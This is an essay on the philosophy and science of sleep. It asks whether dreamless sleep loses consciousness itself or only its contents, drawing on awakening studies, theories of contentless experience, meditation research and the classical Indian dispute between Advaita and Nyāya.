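# Whether sleep is a loss of consciousness or only a loss of its contents

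## What is the difference between losing consciousness and losing its contents?

Consciousness here means subjective experience, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness. A state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in that state. The contents of consciousness are what an experience is of, such as objects, images, sensations, thoughts and feelings. Anyone who loses consciousness also loses its contents, since there is no experience left to have any. Philosophers disagree about whether a person could lose every image, sensation and thought and still have some bare awareness. If so, dreamless sleep is an obvious place to look for it.

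When researchers wake a volunteer from deep sleep and ask what was going through their mind just beforehand, the volunteer often answers "Nothing." The philosopher Evan Thompson (2015), in *Why have neuroscientists thought that consciousness disappears during dreamless sleep?*, notes that people woken from deep sleep tend to report short, fragmentary thoughts or remember nothing. From such answers, scientists have concluded that deep sleepers are aware of little or nothing.

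But the volunteer's answer fits at least four histories:

1. The volunteer had no experience. In the moments before the awakening there was nothing it was like to be that person.
2. The volunteer had an experience and has forgotten it. There was a scene or a thought, and it did not survive the few seconds it takes to wake up and hear a question.
3. The volunteer had a contentless experience, with no images, sensations or thoughts and no sense of being a particular person. "Nothing" is then a fair answer to a question about what was going through the mind.
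4. The volunteer had some faint content and did not count it. The weight of a blanket or a stray word hardly seems worth mentioning to someone who appears to be asking about dreams.

When a volunteer is woken and reports no experience, consciousness had lapsed only if there was no experience. If there was an experience without contents, the volunteer lost the contents but stayed conscious. If the volunteer had an experience with contents and then forgot or discounted it, neither was lost and the report is misleading. These cases can overlap, since a contentless experience may be just as easy to forget as a dream. In every case, we can learn something from the report about the last moments before the awakening, but very little about the hour before that.

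The same ambiguity arises when people are awake. Boulakis, Demertzi and colleagues report in *Spontaneous thoughts and experiences across wakefulness and sleep* that when experimenters interrupt awake people to ask about their thoughts, they typically report a blank 10–15% of the time. Researchers have not agreed on whether such a blank is a moment with no content or one whose content the person failed to notice and remember.

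There is also some direct evidence that people who report "nothing" may have been in different states. Michalak, Marzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure*, asked sleepers who had reported no experience whether they had come out of complete unconsciousness or out of a state with a mere sense of being present or of time passing. The answers split roughly in half. The team woke its volunteers from lighter sleep than the volunteer's in the example, and offering two ready-made descriptions may have suggested one of them to the sleepers. Still, the first answer plainly did not settle what the sleepers themselves thought had happened.

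### Deep sleep and dreamless sleep

Researchers divide sleep into stages by recording eye movements, muscle tone, and the brain's electrical activity, which they measure at the scalp by electroencephalography (EEG). In REM sleep, the eyes move rapidly, brain activity resembles that of wakefulness, and the muscles lose nearly all their tone. All other sleep is non-REM, or NREM, sleep. It runs from N1, the transition from wakefulness, through N2, which takes up about half the night, to N3, which is deep or slow-wave sleep. In N3, large populations of neurons fire and fall silent together, which produces large EEG waves at about 0.5 to 4 cycles per second. Older papers split N3 into stages 3 and 4.

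None of these criteria mentions experience. "Deep" describes the recording and how hard the sleeper is to wake, while "dreamless" describes the sleeper's experience, or lack of it. Yet writers often treat the two words as synonyms, a habit that Windt, Nielsen and Thompson criticise in *Does Consciousness Disappear in Dreamless Sleep?* (2016). They trace it to the early dream researchers, who thought that dreaming was closely associated with REM sleep and that slow-wave sleep generally brought a loss of consciousness.

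That pairing has not held up. People woken from every stage of sleep describe experiences, though less often outside REM sleep. Windt and colleagues discuss a patient whom a video camera recorded in N3 suddenly standing up in bed with an arm raised. The patient later explained that he had been trying to hold up a collapsing roof. If that report is accurate, he was dreaming in deep sleep. So the volunteer's EEG cannot by itself establish that the volunteer was not dreaming, let alone that the volunteer had no experience at all.

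### Four things "unconscious" can mean

People would ordinarily say the volunteer was unconscious before the awakening, but the word can mean at least four things. The volunteer was not awake, was unresponsive (did not react purposefully to a voice or a touch), and was disconnected (had no experience of the surrounding room). The volunteer may also have had no experience at all.

Anaesthetists have a practical reason to distinguish consciousness from responsiveness, because a patient who cannot move may still feel the surgery. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, a 2026 review of the anaesthetic ketamine, defines consciousness as subjective experience of any kind, connectedness as experience of the external environment, and responsiveness as overt behaviour. *Mechanisms Underlying Disorders of Consciousness* (2021) adds that any experience counts as consciousness, whatever it is about.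 Under that definition, a patient in an operating theatre who is dreaming of a beach is conscious.

Dreams are what show that not being awake, not responding and being disconnected do not add up to having no experience. A dreamer is typically in all three conditions at once. The dreamer lies still, does not answer, and knows nothing of the bedroom, and meanwhile there is something it is like to be running for a train. (The conditions are not perfectly tidy even so: as Boulakis and colleagues point out, sleep sharply reduces responsiveness without abolishing it, and sleepers go on processing sounds in fairly complex ways.)

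*Foundations of Human Consciousness* (2021) found the same gap under anaesthetic drugs as well as in sleep. The researchers gave 39 healthy men propofol or dexmedetomidine until they stopped responding, and in a second experiment studied 37 healthy men in NREM sleep. They woke the men and interviewed them at once. Most of the unresponsive men reported experiences that came from within, with no sign that they had been aware of the room. This evidence again depends on what people say on waking, so the true share would be higher than the reported one if some men forgot their experiences, and lower if some experiences arose during the awakening itself.

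Patients in a vegetative state, now more often called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, open their eyes and go through cycles of sleep and waking but show no purposeful response. In *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Mechanisms of General Anesthetics Modulate Different Dimensions of Consciousness*, Mashour and Hudetz (2017) say this suggests that wakefulness can also occur without conscious content. The evidence is only suggestive, because an unresponsive patient may have experiences that nobody can detect.

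Mashour and Hudetz also distinguish the "level" of consciousness from its contents, and these common terms can mislead. By level they mean how alert, attentive and responsive someone is, and they note that researchers sometimes use the term as a synonym for wakefulness. In that sense, a vivid dreamer has a low level of consciousness but plenty of content. So when a paper reports that the level of consciousness falls in deep sleep, it may mean only that sleepers are harder to rouse, not that they are having no experience.

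### The default view

Many scientists and philosophers nonetheless hold that all experience in sleep is dreaming, so a sleeper who is not dreaming is not conscious. Windt and colleagues call this the default view. They illustrate it with a much-quoted 2008 definition by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, that consciousness "is what vanishes every night when we fall into a dreamless sleep" and returns when we wake up or dream. The philosopher John Searle gave a similar account in *Consciousness* (2000). He defines consciousness as inner, qualitative, subjective states of sentience or awareness, and says that it "begins when we wake in the morning from a dreamless sleep". He also counts dreams as a form of consciousness.

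Taken as strict definitions, these formulations already settle the question about the volunteer. If consciousness is defined as what goes missing in dreamless sleep, then no one can be conscious in dreamless sleep, and no laboratory result could show otherwise. Windt makes the same point in *Just in Time* (2015), arguing that on the default view the idea of experience during dreamless sleep involves a contradiction.

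"Dreamless sleep" in Tononi's sentence can be read in two ways. If it means sleep without any experience, the sentence is trivially true and doesn't help us decide whether the volunteer was in dreamless sleep. If it means N3, the sentence makes a substantive claim about what people experience when their brains produce slow waves, and that claim could be false. The definition seems both obvious and informative only if we switch between these two meanings.

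Searle says he wants a common-sense definition, good enough to identify what is being investigated, rather than a finished scientific one. A rough contrast works well for that purpose, since nearly everyone understands the difference between a busy waking morning and a blank stretch of the night. His first clause, about subjective states of sentience, leaves open whether deep sleepers have any, but his second clause, about when consciousness starts and stops, introduces a factual assumption.

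In *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), Tononi described the loss of consciousness between falling asleep and waking as "relative, rather than absolute", because reports taken immediately after waking show some degree of consciousness through much of sleep. Tononi took awakenings without any dream report to suggest a marked reduction of consciousness. That inference fails if the sleepers had forgotten a dream, or if they had a bare awareness that nobody asked about.

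### A narrower use of the word

The philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy reserved "consciousness" for the waking state, with thinking and self-knowledge at its centre. On this usage, a dreamer has experiences without being conscious. One reason for using the word this way is that someone who is awake can usually direct their own thinking, weigh a question and make up their mind, while a typical dreamer cannot. Matthew Soteriou (2017) develops O'Shaughnessy's ideas in *Dreams, agency, and judgement*, proposing that an account of wakeful consciousness should centre on our capacity to exercise agency over our mental lives.

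In O'Shaughnessy's vocabulary, sleep is always a loss of consciousness, even during the most vivid nightmare. This is as much a matter of definition as Tononi's formula, and we can still ask whether the volunteer was having any experience, as long as we use the word "experience" instead of "consciousness".

*Time in the Dream* (Crowther and Soteriou, 2017) sets out O'Shaughnessy's view that only someone who is having an experience is conscious of "now", and so of time passing. Someone who sleeps dreamlessly from 6.00 to 6.10 may still believe at 6.05 that a telephone will ring at 6.05, since beliefs persist through sleep, but cannot pick out that moment as "now". Crowther and Soteriou assume that dreamless sleepers have no experience, so their discussion is not evidence for that claim. But it does give us a way to recognise an exception. If someone woken from sleep truly had a sense of time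 passing while asleep, with nothing else going on, then by O'Shaughnessy's standard that sleeper was having an experience.

### What counts as a dream

How much of the night is dreamless depends on what we call a dream. Some researchers have applied the word to any mental activity in sleep, while others have reserved it for complex hallucinatory episodes. Under the broad definition, every experience during sleep is a dream and the default view is true by stipulation. In a 2016 commentary on the work of Windt, Nielsen and Thompson, the philosopher Alva Noë agreed with them that this is a bad approach because lumping all sleep experience together means missing its variety.

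Windt and colleagues adopt a narrower definition, the simulation view. A dream, on this view, is an "immersive spatiotemporal hallucination" that occurs during sleep or in the passage between sleep and waking. In plainer words, the dreamer seems to be present in a world that is not there, and experiences it from a point of view inside it. Running for an imaginary train qualifies. Three kinds of sleep experience do not:

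- isolated images, sounds or feelings of movement without a surrounding scene, and plain thinking in words;
- perceptions and bodily sensations that depend mainly on real stimulation, such as feeling an actual cold draught;
- experiences without imagery or thought, and without any sense of self, if these occur at all.

Some cases stay unclear, as Windt and colleagues admit. A sleeper might feel a real pain in the leg and experience it in a hallucinated hospital, and there may be no fact about whether that is a dream. In NHPR's *Are We Conscious During Dreamless Sleep?*, Noë more fundamentally doubts that dreams in general are simulations, and suspects that the contrast between immersive dreams and static fragments rests on a metaphor taken from virtual reality and photographs. The objection has some force against the theory of what dreams are. It matters less when the definition is used only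 to classify sleepers, because we can separate those who describe a surrounding world from those who do not without deciding how the brain produces either experience.

The choice of definition changes how the same sleep is classified. Suppose the volunteer had been silently repeating a word, without experiencing any scene. Under the broad definition this is a dream, but under the simulation view it is an experience during dreamless sleep, and therefore a counterexample to the default view.

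### Always, sometimes or never conscious

If dreams are defined as immersive experiences, one can take three views of dreamless sleep. The default view is that it is always unconscious. Windt and colleagues argue that it is sometimes conscious, and treat it as an open empirical question whether sleep ever involves a complete loss of experience. Some schools of Indian philosophy, notably Advaita Vedānta, hold that consciousness continues throughout dreamless sleep, even when it has no object.

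The claim that dreamless sleep is always unconscious is much easier to refute than the claim that it is always conscious. One trustworthy report of silent thinking or an isolated image from a sleeper who was not dreaming would refute the first claim. Such reports are frequent at sleep onset and in NREM sleep, so the claim is already doubtful if we define dreams as simulations. A defender of the second claim can meet every answer of "nothing" by saying that the sleeper forgot, overlooked a faint experience, or had an experience without content. The second claim is hard to refute because the evidence against it is weak, which gives us no positive reason to believe it.

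Isolated thoughts and images are still contents, though. A defender of the default view can accept that they are conscious, widen the definition of dreaming to include them, and hold that consciousness is lost once every image, sensation and thought has gone. This version is harder to refute, because one would have to show that the volunteer could have been conscious without being conscious of anything in particular.

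## Can there be consciousness with no content at all?

If the volunteer was conscious of nothing in particular, then consciousness remained after every image, sensation and thought had gone. Whether that is possible depends on how consciousness relates to its contents. Searle described two ways of thinking about this relationship.

On the building-block model, a person's experience at any moment consists of separate parts, such as the taste of coffee, the sound of a brook and the sight of a table. Each part is conscious in its own right, and being conscious means having at least one of them. Searle's example is the work of the neuroscientists Andreas Bartels and Semir Zeki, who write of many "micro-consciousnesses" at different stages of perception. If this model is right, a sleeper who loses every part has lost consciousness.

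On the unified-field model, which Searle prefers, consciousness is a single field, and particular experiences are changes in it. He asks readers to imagine waking from a dreamless sleep in a completely dark room, before any train of thought has started. That state differs from the unconsciousness that came before, and Searle calls the difference basal, or background, consciousness. When the light goes on, the sight of the room modifies a field that already existed. If the field exists before particular experiences do, perhaps it could exist without them.

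Searle thinks evidence should settle the choice. Suppose experimenters could trigger, in a totally unconscious patient, exactly the brain activity that underlies seeing red. On the building-block model, the patient should experience red and nothing else. Searle doubts this would happen, because he thinks only an already conscious brain can have a visual experience, but he admits that research may prove him wrong.

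The person in Searle's dark room still feels the pressure of the bed and the covers, so their consciousness has some content. Searle takes the dreamless sleep that came before to be unconscious. His model therefore allows a conscious field without contents, but he offers no example of one.

### Does the field need contents?

The philosopher Tim Bayne defends the field model but rejects the empty field. In *Conscious States and Conscious Creatures* (2007), he argues that the field model explains why experiences come and go together. Someone with toothache who hears a chainsaw has one overall experience that includes both. If the brain made the two separately and then joined them, we would expect the joining to fail occasionally and leave experiences that belonged to no whole. Bayne knows of no disorder in which this happens. He also points out that people waking from dreamless sleep do not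 regain sight first, then hearing, then emotion.

A building-block theorist can answer the last point by saying that all our experiences might depend on some common supply without being parts of one field, just as the appliances in a house work separately but all go off when the power station fails. Bayne grants that this is possible but finds the field explanation simpler.

Bayne then considers an objection to his own side. Something cannot be coloured without being some specific colour, such as red or blue. If being conscious is related to particular experiences as being coloured is to being red, nobody can be conscious without being conscious in some specific way. Bayne agrees, and adapts a line of Kant's to say that a field without content is empty and content outside a field is blind. He locates the mechanisms for the field mainly in the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain,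 and the brainstem systems connected to it. He locates the mechanisms for most contents in the cortex. If only the field mechanisms were active, he says, there would be nothing it is like to be that person.

So we can accept the unified field and still conclude that a sleeper without contents is unconscious. But the comparison with colour shows only that anyone who is conscious must be conscious in some specific way, not that every such way involves an image, sensation or thought. If bare awareness has a feel of its own, it is one more way of being conscious, much as grey is a colour even though it has no hue.

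The philosopher Jakob Hohwy (2007), in *The Search for Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, also finds it very hard to accept that a completely empty field is conscious in any sense. He suspects it is a mistake to treat "being conscious" and "having conscious contents" as two properties. A sugar cube dissolves only if someone puts it in water and the water is in a normal state, yet we don't say the cube has two kinds of solubility. Likewise, Hohwy suggests, consciousness is one property that needs both background conditions in the brain and activity specific to some content.

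If he is right, asking whether consciousness could survive without contents is like asking whether sugar could dissolve without being put in anything. I don't think the analogy is strong enough to settle the question, since we know how sugar behaves from trying it.

Nobody has yet managed to remove every content from a conscious person and check what is left.

Hohwy (2009), in *The neural correlates of consciousness*, explains why the usual experiments cannot show whether a person could be conscious with no content at all. Researchers who compare conscious with unconscious people generally present some content to both. For example, they play clicks to a patient in a vegetative state and again after the patient has recovered, or ask the patient to imagine playing tennis. Such a comparison may show only what the recovered patient's brain does differently. Hohwy doubts that an empty conscious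 field exists, but suggests that the states master meditators report are the best candidates. He notes that the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who has mostly studied specific contents, also leaves this possibility open.

### Is deep sleep low on a scale of consciousness?

Saying that a deep sleeper is merely less conscious than a dreamer might avoid the dispute, but it relies on a ranking that Bayne disputes. Clinicians and neuroscientists often arrange global states along a single line from coma to ordinary wakefulness, with anaesthesia, deep sleep, REM sleep and drowsiness in between. This makes a drowsy person or a dreamer less conscious than an alert one, and Bayne sees no reason to believe that. He thinks the states differ in what people can do with their experiences. An alert person can reason about what they see and remember it later, and a dreamer mostly cannot.

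Bayne, Hohwy and the neuroscientist Adrian Owen developed the objection in 2016. They argued that global states differ in several respects, including the range of contents a person can have and how freely the person can use them in thought and action. A state may be high in one respect and low in another, so the states can't all be placed in a single ranking. Windt and colleagues likewise want to describe sleep along several dimensions rather than one.

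This matters for the volunteer because having less content need not mean being less conscious. If we measure consciousness by how much content someone has, a state with no content scores zero by definition, which settles the question before we study any sleepers. Rejecting that measure leaves the question open, but it does not show that experience can continue with no content at all.

### The argument from representation

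The most direct case against contentless experience has two premises:

1. Every experience represents something.
2. A contentless experience would represent nothing.

Srinivasan (2020) notes in *Consciousness Without Content* that many theories of consciousness treat intentionality, the property of being about something, as essential. On these theories, there are no contentless experiences.

Introspection offers some support for the first premise. When we look at a clear sky and try to attend to our experience of blue, rather than to the blue, we seem to find only the blue. The philosopher G. E. Moore wrote that the awareness itself is "as if it were diaphanous". If all we ever find in an experience is what it is an experience of, it is hard to see what could remain without that.

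But failing to notice something is weak evidence that it isn't there, particularly if it is there all the time. Moore himself thought we can pick out the awareness if we look attentively enough, and many meditators say they have learned to do this.

Josipovic and Miskovic (2020), in *Nondual Awareness and Minimal Phenomenal Experience*, reject the first premise. They deny that all knowing has to pass through mental representations. On their account there is a basic awareness that knows itself to be aware without representing itself as an object, and they call it nondual because it involves no split between a subject and what the subject knows. They borrow a traditional comparison with a mirror, which stays the same whatever it reflects. Such awareness could accompany a crowded waking scene or, in principle, no scene at all. (Classical Indian philosophers had a similar dispute: the Nyāya school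 held that cognition always has an object distinct from itself, and the Advaitins denied it.)

The mirror analogy makes the position easy to picture, but a critic will say it assumes that there is a mirror as well as the reflections, which is the point in dispute. Josipovic and Miskovic rely largely on contemplative texts and practitioners' descriptions, and a practitioner who has learned to expect self-knowing awareness may describe an experience in those terms.

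The philosopher Thomas Metzinger instead rejects the second premise. As Srinivasan explains, Metzinger thinks that so-called contentless states represent something so abstract that the person takes the experience to be empty. Contentless experience would then, strictly speaking, be an illusion, though the states people call contentless would still be real.

### Four senses of "content"

These writers often seem to disagree about facts when they are partly disagreeing about a word. "Content" can mean at least four things:

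- Images, sensations, thoughts and emotions. Woods, Windt and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective Experiences of Committed Meditators Across Practices Aiming for Contentless States*, use the word in roughly this way when they describe contentless experience as an absence of mental content such as thoughts and perceptions.
- An object, meaning something that the experience is about and that is distinct from the experience.
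- Anything the experience represents, including things the person has no concept for and would never mention.
- Any felt character at all.

An experience without images, sensations, thoughts or emotions involves no obvious contradiction, although an experience without any felt character is a contradiction in terms. The argument from representation concerns only whether an experience represents something, so it does not rule out an experience that has no images or thoughts but represents, say, the passing of time.

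The senses of "content" are easy to confuse, even within one discussion. Josipovic and Miskovic describe some episodes of lucid deep sleep as having no phenomenal content "other than awareness itself", which makes awareness one of the contents. Metzinger's position is similar. *The Quality of Consciousness*, a review of his book *The Elephant and the Blind*, quotes his conclusion that there is "a distinct phenomenal character of awareness itself". If so, pure awareness has content in the broadest sense, and the open question is whether it has any in the narrower senses.

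### What dreamless experiences lack

Windt, Nielsen and Thompson classify dreamless sleep experiences by what each kind lacks compared with a dream. In their sense of the word, a dream places the sleeper in a hallucinated world.

| Kind of experience | Example | What it lacks | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated imagery and sleep thinking | A static picture, a single sound, a thought going round and round | A surrounding scene, and usually the story and development of a dream | Images or thoughts |
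| Perception and bodily sensation | Feeling a real pain or a real touch | A world that the brain produces largely by itself | Sensations that depend on actual stimulation |
| Selfless or contentless states | What some experienced meditators call witnessing sleep | A scene, specific imagery, thoughts, and the sense of being a particular self | Disputed |

The sleeper with a repetitive thought and the sleeper with a sore leg both have conscious contents, so they don't help us decide whether consciousness can continue without any. Only the selfless states are relevant to that question, and Windt and colleagues caution that researchers would first have to establish rigorously that such states occur.

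The classification also leaves the last cell of the table open. Describing a state as lacking scenes, images, thoughts and a self does not distinguish it from having no experience, which lacks them too. Anyone who believes in selfless sleep experience has to say what that experience does include.

### A sense of time

Windt proposes that the experience of time remains when all other content is gone. In some very simple dreams, there are no other characters, objects or visible surroundings, and not even a dream body, but the dreamer still seems to be located somewhere, at some moment. Windt treats this "here and now" as the simplest way of experiencing oneself as a self. She then asks whether the sense of place or the sense of time could occur without the other.

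Windt finds it hard to imagine a "here" without a "now", because an experience with no duration or place in time hardly seems to be an experience. She finds a "now" without a "here" easier to imagine, because a thought takes time but doesn't always seem to be anywhere. Being "here" also means being at one point in a wider space, which already separates a self from its surroundings. She sees no such separation in a bare "now". She concludes that dreamless sleep experience may be "pure subjective temporality", a felt present without a sense of self.

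Windt follows William James and Edmund Husserl in thinking that even the shortest felt present lasts a little while, so the experience would include some sense of duration. It would not include a sense of succession, because there are no separate events to follow one another. She acknowledges that the felt present may turn out to be momentary, and she does not want to rely too heavily on her conceptual argument without reports to support it. She also speculates that such experience could help explain how people wake with a sense of how long they have slept.

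Windt describes the state as devoid of any *further* intentional content, which leaves open that it has some. It includes no images, thoughts or self, but a sense of duration looks very much like a sense *of* something. Someone who believes that all experience is representation can say that this one represents time, without giving up either premise of the argument. Windt's proposal is best read as describing an experience with one very thin content.

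According to Srinivasan, Metzinger objects instead that people who describe pure awareness typically report having no sense of time, and that the idea of an empty "now" is unclear. Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's page for *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience Project*, which Metzinger leads, lists time representation among the things that consciousness is assumed not to need. Windt has a possible answer. She suggests that when the sense of self disappears, the "now" may seem to stretch indefinitely, and a person may call this timeless because nothing in it comes before or after anything else. Reports of timelessness would then fit an experience with duration but no succession. An ordinary description given afterwards probably could not distinguish such an experience from a truly timeless one.

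### A feeling of being alive

Thompson suggests that consciousness without content could be sentience, meaning a feeling of being alive. He also holds that in deep sleep we are aware of no object and no "I" that knows, but still feel this absence. Windt takes up this point and describes dreamless sleep experience as an absence that the sleeper experiences.

Feeling an absence is different from feeling nothing. When a refrigerator stops humming, someone in the kitchen may notice the silence, but a person under deep anaesthesia does not. Noticing the silence is still an experience with content, namely that something is missing. If a deep sleeper feels the absence of thoughts in a similar way, the sleeper's state still has content even though it contains no thoughts.

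The feeling of being alive may be a bodily feeling, some faint background of warmth, breath and heartbeat. If so, it is a familiar sort of content that belongs with the bodily sensations in the table, and researchers can at least ask about it. If it isn't bodily, we need to know how it differs from simply being conscious. Otherwise, the claim that sleepers keep a feeling of being alive means little more than that they are still having some experience.

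### Minimal phenomenal experience

Windt offered pure temporality as a candidate for "minimal phenomenal experience", the simplest form in which a state can be conscious. Metzinger (2020), in *Minimal phenomenal experience*, starts from a different candidate, the pure awareness that people report in meditation. He uses sixteen case studies of such reports and six constraints from the existing literature to describe what a minimal experience would be like.

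Srinivasan lists the six constraints. One is tonic alertness, a sustained readiness to respond without attending to anything in particular. Another is the absence of intentional content, or alternatively a content of "absence". The other four are self-luminosity (the awareness seems to reveal itself), availability to introspection, a quality of knowing, and transparency.

The ascending reticular arousal system, a network that begins in the brainstem, helps set how awake the brain is. Metzinger suggests that the brain keeps a predictive model of this system's signal in order to regulate it, and that minimal phenomenal experience is the content of that model. The signal isn't about anything, so an experience that represents it seems to be about nothing. In a later version of the hypothesis, he describes the experience as a representation of tonic alertness.

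On this account, pure awareness represents the brain's own alertness. It is contentless only in that it has no images, thoughts or sensations, and no object that the person could name. The hypothesis would explain why people describe such states as empty even though they are not. Meditators' descriptions alone cannot establish whether it is true of the brain.

It is also less obvious how the proposal applies to sleep, because a deep sleeper has very little alertness. Josipovic and Miskovic complain that Windt's term originally referred to states with little content *and* low arousal, and that later writers have stretched it to cover many contemplative states with different levels of both. Metzinger could reply that the brain may represent alertness when there is little of it, just as a dreaming brain represents a street when there is no street. That would allow pure awareness in deep sleep,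 but it would weaken the link between the experience and the arousal system, which is what made the hypothesis testable.

### Are "contentless" meditative states contentless?

If anyone has experiences with no content, it should be people who train for them. *Silence in Shamatha, Transcendental, and Stillness Meditation* (Woods, Windt and Carter, 2020) begins a systematic review of texts by experts in three practices said to aim for such experiences. It uses evidence synthesis, a method with explicit rules for selecting and analysing texts, which make it harder to pick only the passages that suit a theory.

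Woods, Windt and Carter, in *Evidence synthesis indicates contentless experiences in meditation are neither truly contentless nor identical*, found that the experts describe wakefulness, naturalness, calm, bliss or joy, and freedom. The three practices also differed in at least four respects, chiefly because the Buddhist practice Shamatha involves much steadier attention and greater vividness. Contrary to the usual description, the team concluded that in many and perhaps most cases the experiences are not truly contentless, and that they are not all the same state of pure consciousness.

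Joy and calm are contents in the ordinary sense, so this finding holds whether or not a bare "now" counts as one. But the experts wrote as members of their traditions, often to teach, and some may have mentioned joy because it comes just before or after the silent phase, or because their tradition expects it. The phrase "many and perhaps most" also leaves room for exceptions. The evidence undermines the case for citing these practices as established examples of contentless consciousness, but it doesn't show that no meditator has ever had such an experience.

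Srinivasan reports a more general difficulty raised by Metzinger. If a state involved no sense of self or time, it is unclear how anyone could later remember having been in it, or when it began and how long it lasted. Losoncz, in *Is Meditation the Royal Road That Leads to Pure Consciousness?*, questions for other reasons whether meditation is the best way to study pure consciousness. One practical advantage of studying sleep instead is that almost everyone sleeps, including people who have not learned from a contemplative tradition what they ought to find.

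### If presence counts as content

If we count a sense of presence, or of time passing, as content, then consciousness without content is impossible in sleep, but only because of how we define "content". The volunteer who answered "Nothing" might still have had that sense of presence just before waking, and if so, was conscious.

The default view would also still face a problem, because even its more cautious defenders would be wrong about a sleeper who had only a sense of presence. They could reply that this sleeper was dreaming, but that would stretch the ordinary meaning of "dream" a long way, since the experience had no scene, imagery or dreamer.

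Counting presence as content does make the two explanations of the volunteer's answer harder to distinguish. A volunteer who had a bare sense of presence and one who vaguely felt the weight of a blanket would both have had a thin content that they did not mention. The distinction is still useful because the blanket is a particular thing that a follow-up question could bring to mind, while a sense of presence might accompany every experience we have and go unnoticed for that reason.

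Do sleepers ever have a sense of presence with nothing else going on? If they do, does it come and go or last through the night, and can people tell it apart from having had no experience? We can't answer these questions by analysing the concept of content, because the answers depend on what people can say after they wake up. Someone who wakes feeling rested and reports a peaceful, empty stretch of time may be remembering it or only inferring it.

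## Does remembering a good night's sleep show that one was conscious?

After a dreamless night, people often say something like "I slept well, and I knew nothing." Philosophers in India argued for more than a thousand years about how anyone could know this. The Yoga school and Advaita Vedānta, which identifies the self with pure consciousness, said that sleepers remember it and so must have been aware while they slept. The Nyāya school, which specialised in logic and the theory of knowledge, replied that sleepers infer it after they wake.

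In *Dreamless Sleep, the Embodied Mind, and Consciousness*, Thompson reconstructs this dispute for modern sleep scientists. He thinks the Advaitins' argument counts against the default view, though he does not adopt their metaphysics.

### Sleep in the Yoga tradition

The earliest version of the memory argument that Thompson knows of is in Vyāsa's commentary on the *Yoga Sūtras*, from the third or fourth century. The sūtras define yoga as the stilling of the mind's fluctuations and list five kinds: correct cognition, error, imagination, sleep and memory. So sleep, like error, is an activity of the mind that a yogi has to still.

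The sūtras say that sleep rests on an "absence". The traditional commentators take this to be the absence of an object, not of consciousness. On their reading, the sleeper feels this absence and can recall it in the morning.

Vyāsa adds that people recall three kinds of sleep: peaceful, disturbed and heavy. This supports the argument, because if sleepers noticed only a gap, it should be much the same from night to night. But the support is limited, since someone who wakes up groggy may call the night heavy for that reason alone.

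### The argument from memory

Śaṅkara, the best-known Advaitin, wrote in about the eighth century. Prasad (2000), in *Dreamless Sleep and Soul*, translates his version of the waking statement as "I slept happily and I do not remember anything of that state". A later Advaita poem, the *Pañcadaśī*, compresses the reasoning into a single verse. In the translation in ShiningWorld's *Panchadasi Verses Chapters 1 2* (2020), a person waking from deep sleep remembers a lack of perception, and people remember only what they have experienced. Spelled out, the argument runs:

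1. Someone who wakes from dreamless sleep is aware of having slept peacefully and known nothing.
2. The person knows this directly, from memory, without reasoning it out.
3. Memory needs a trace, and only an earlier experience can leave one.
4. So the person experienced the peace and the not-knowing while asleep.
5. Anyone who experiences something is conscious, so the person was conscious in dreamless sleep.

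The third premise was fairly uncontroversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology in Classical Indian Philosophy*, the classical schools shared a theory that explained memory by mental dispositions, or latent impressions. The Nyāya philosophers disputed the second premise instead.

The fourth line also raised a problem, since it is unclear how anyone could experience not knowing. Advaitins answered that ignorance is something positive, like the darkness that hides the things in a room. Dasgupta (1922) explains in *History of Indian Philosophy* that the sixteenth-century Advaitin Madhusūdana took the words "I did not know anything so long" to refer to this positive ignorance. His opponent Vyāsatīrtha found that far-fetched. According to *A History of Indian Philosophy Volume 4*, he argued that "I am ignorant" just means "I do not know", even though it contains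 no "not". If Vyāsatīrtha is right, the sleeper's words report a lack of knowledge, which could have existed without anyone being aware of it at the time.

### The Nyāya reply

Nyāya philosophers set out inferences in five steps: a claim, a reason, a general rule, an example that both sides accept, and the claim again, now established. Their stock case is a fire on a hill. There is fire on the hill, because there is smoke, and wherever there is smoke there is fire, as in a kitchen; so there is fire on the hill. Thompson puts their account of sleep into the same form:

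1. While I was in dreamless sleep, I knew nothing.
2. This is because I was in a special state (I was not awake), or because my senses and mental faculties had shut down.
3. Whenever I am in such a state, or my faculties have shut down, I know nothing.
4. Fainting and a blow to the head are examples.
5. So while I was in dreamless sleep, I knew nothing.

Nyāya philosophers claim that the sleeper makes this inference implicitly on waking, and that spelling it out in full shows it to be sound. The sleeper also has simpler evidence. Remembering nothing suggests having known nothing, and feeling rested suggests having slept well. Neither inference requires the sleeper to have been aware of anything during the night.

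The five steps are Thompson's reconstruction of the reasoning as its Advaitin opponents understood it, so a Nyāya philosopher might have given a version that is harder to attack.

### Why each school needed its answer

Both schools held that the same self falls asleep and wakes up, but they disagreed about what that self is.

Nyāya holds that the self is a non-physical substance that is conscious only some of the time. Consciousness arises in it when the senses and the mind work on an object, and no act of cognition is its own object. In dreamless sleep there is no object, so the self continues without consciousness.

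The school proposed a mechanism for how consciousness stops in sleep. *Jaina Epistemology* explains the problem it had to solve: the self and the mind are both eternal, and if their contact were eternal too, consciousness would never stop and sleep would be impossible. One answer was that during sleep the mind slips into an artery called the *purītat* and loses contact with the self. A later answer was that consciousness requires contact with the sense of touch, which fills the whole body except that artery. According to the book, none of these explanations is convincing.

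For Advaita, the self is consciousness, which reveals itself whether or not it has an object. If consciousness stopped at night, the self would stop too, and the person who fell asleep could not be the one who wakes up. Thompson points out that this makes Advaita less flexible than Nyāya. A Nyāya philosopher could accept that a sleeper occasionally has a thought, since a thought has an object, but an Advaitin can't accept even a moment of unconsciousness.

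Each school thus had an answer before it considered what people report on waking. Prasad particularly criticizes the Advaitins for this, accusing them of relying on scripture and prior commitments to interpret a present feeling of relaxation as evidence of past bliss.

### Does the inference presuppose what it concludes?

The Advaitins replied that the sleeper can't establish the premise of the Nyāya inference. The sleeper is supposed to conclude "I knew nothing" from "I was in a special state". But if the sleeper's reason for thinking the state was special is "I knew nothing in it", the reasoning is circular.

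The sleeper might give the other reason, that the senses had shut down, and infer this from how refreshed the senses feel now. But the sleeper would already have to know that refreshed senses have usually been inactive beforehand, and nobody observes their own senses being inactive. Any further inference used to support this one would itself need support, and so on without end. The Advaitins concluded that sleepers must know their own ignorance by memory.

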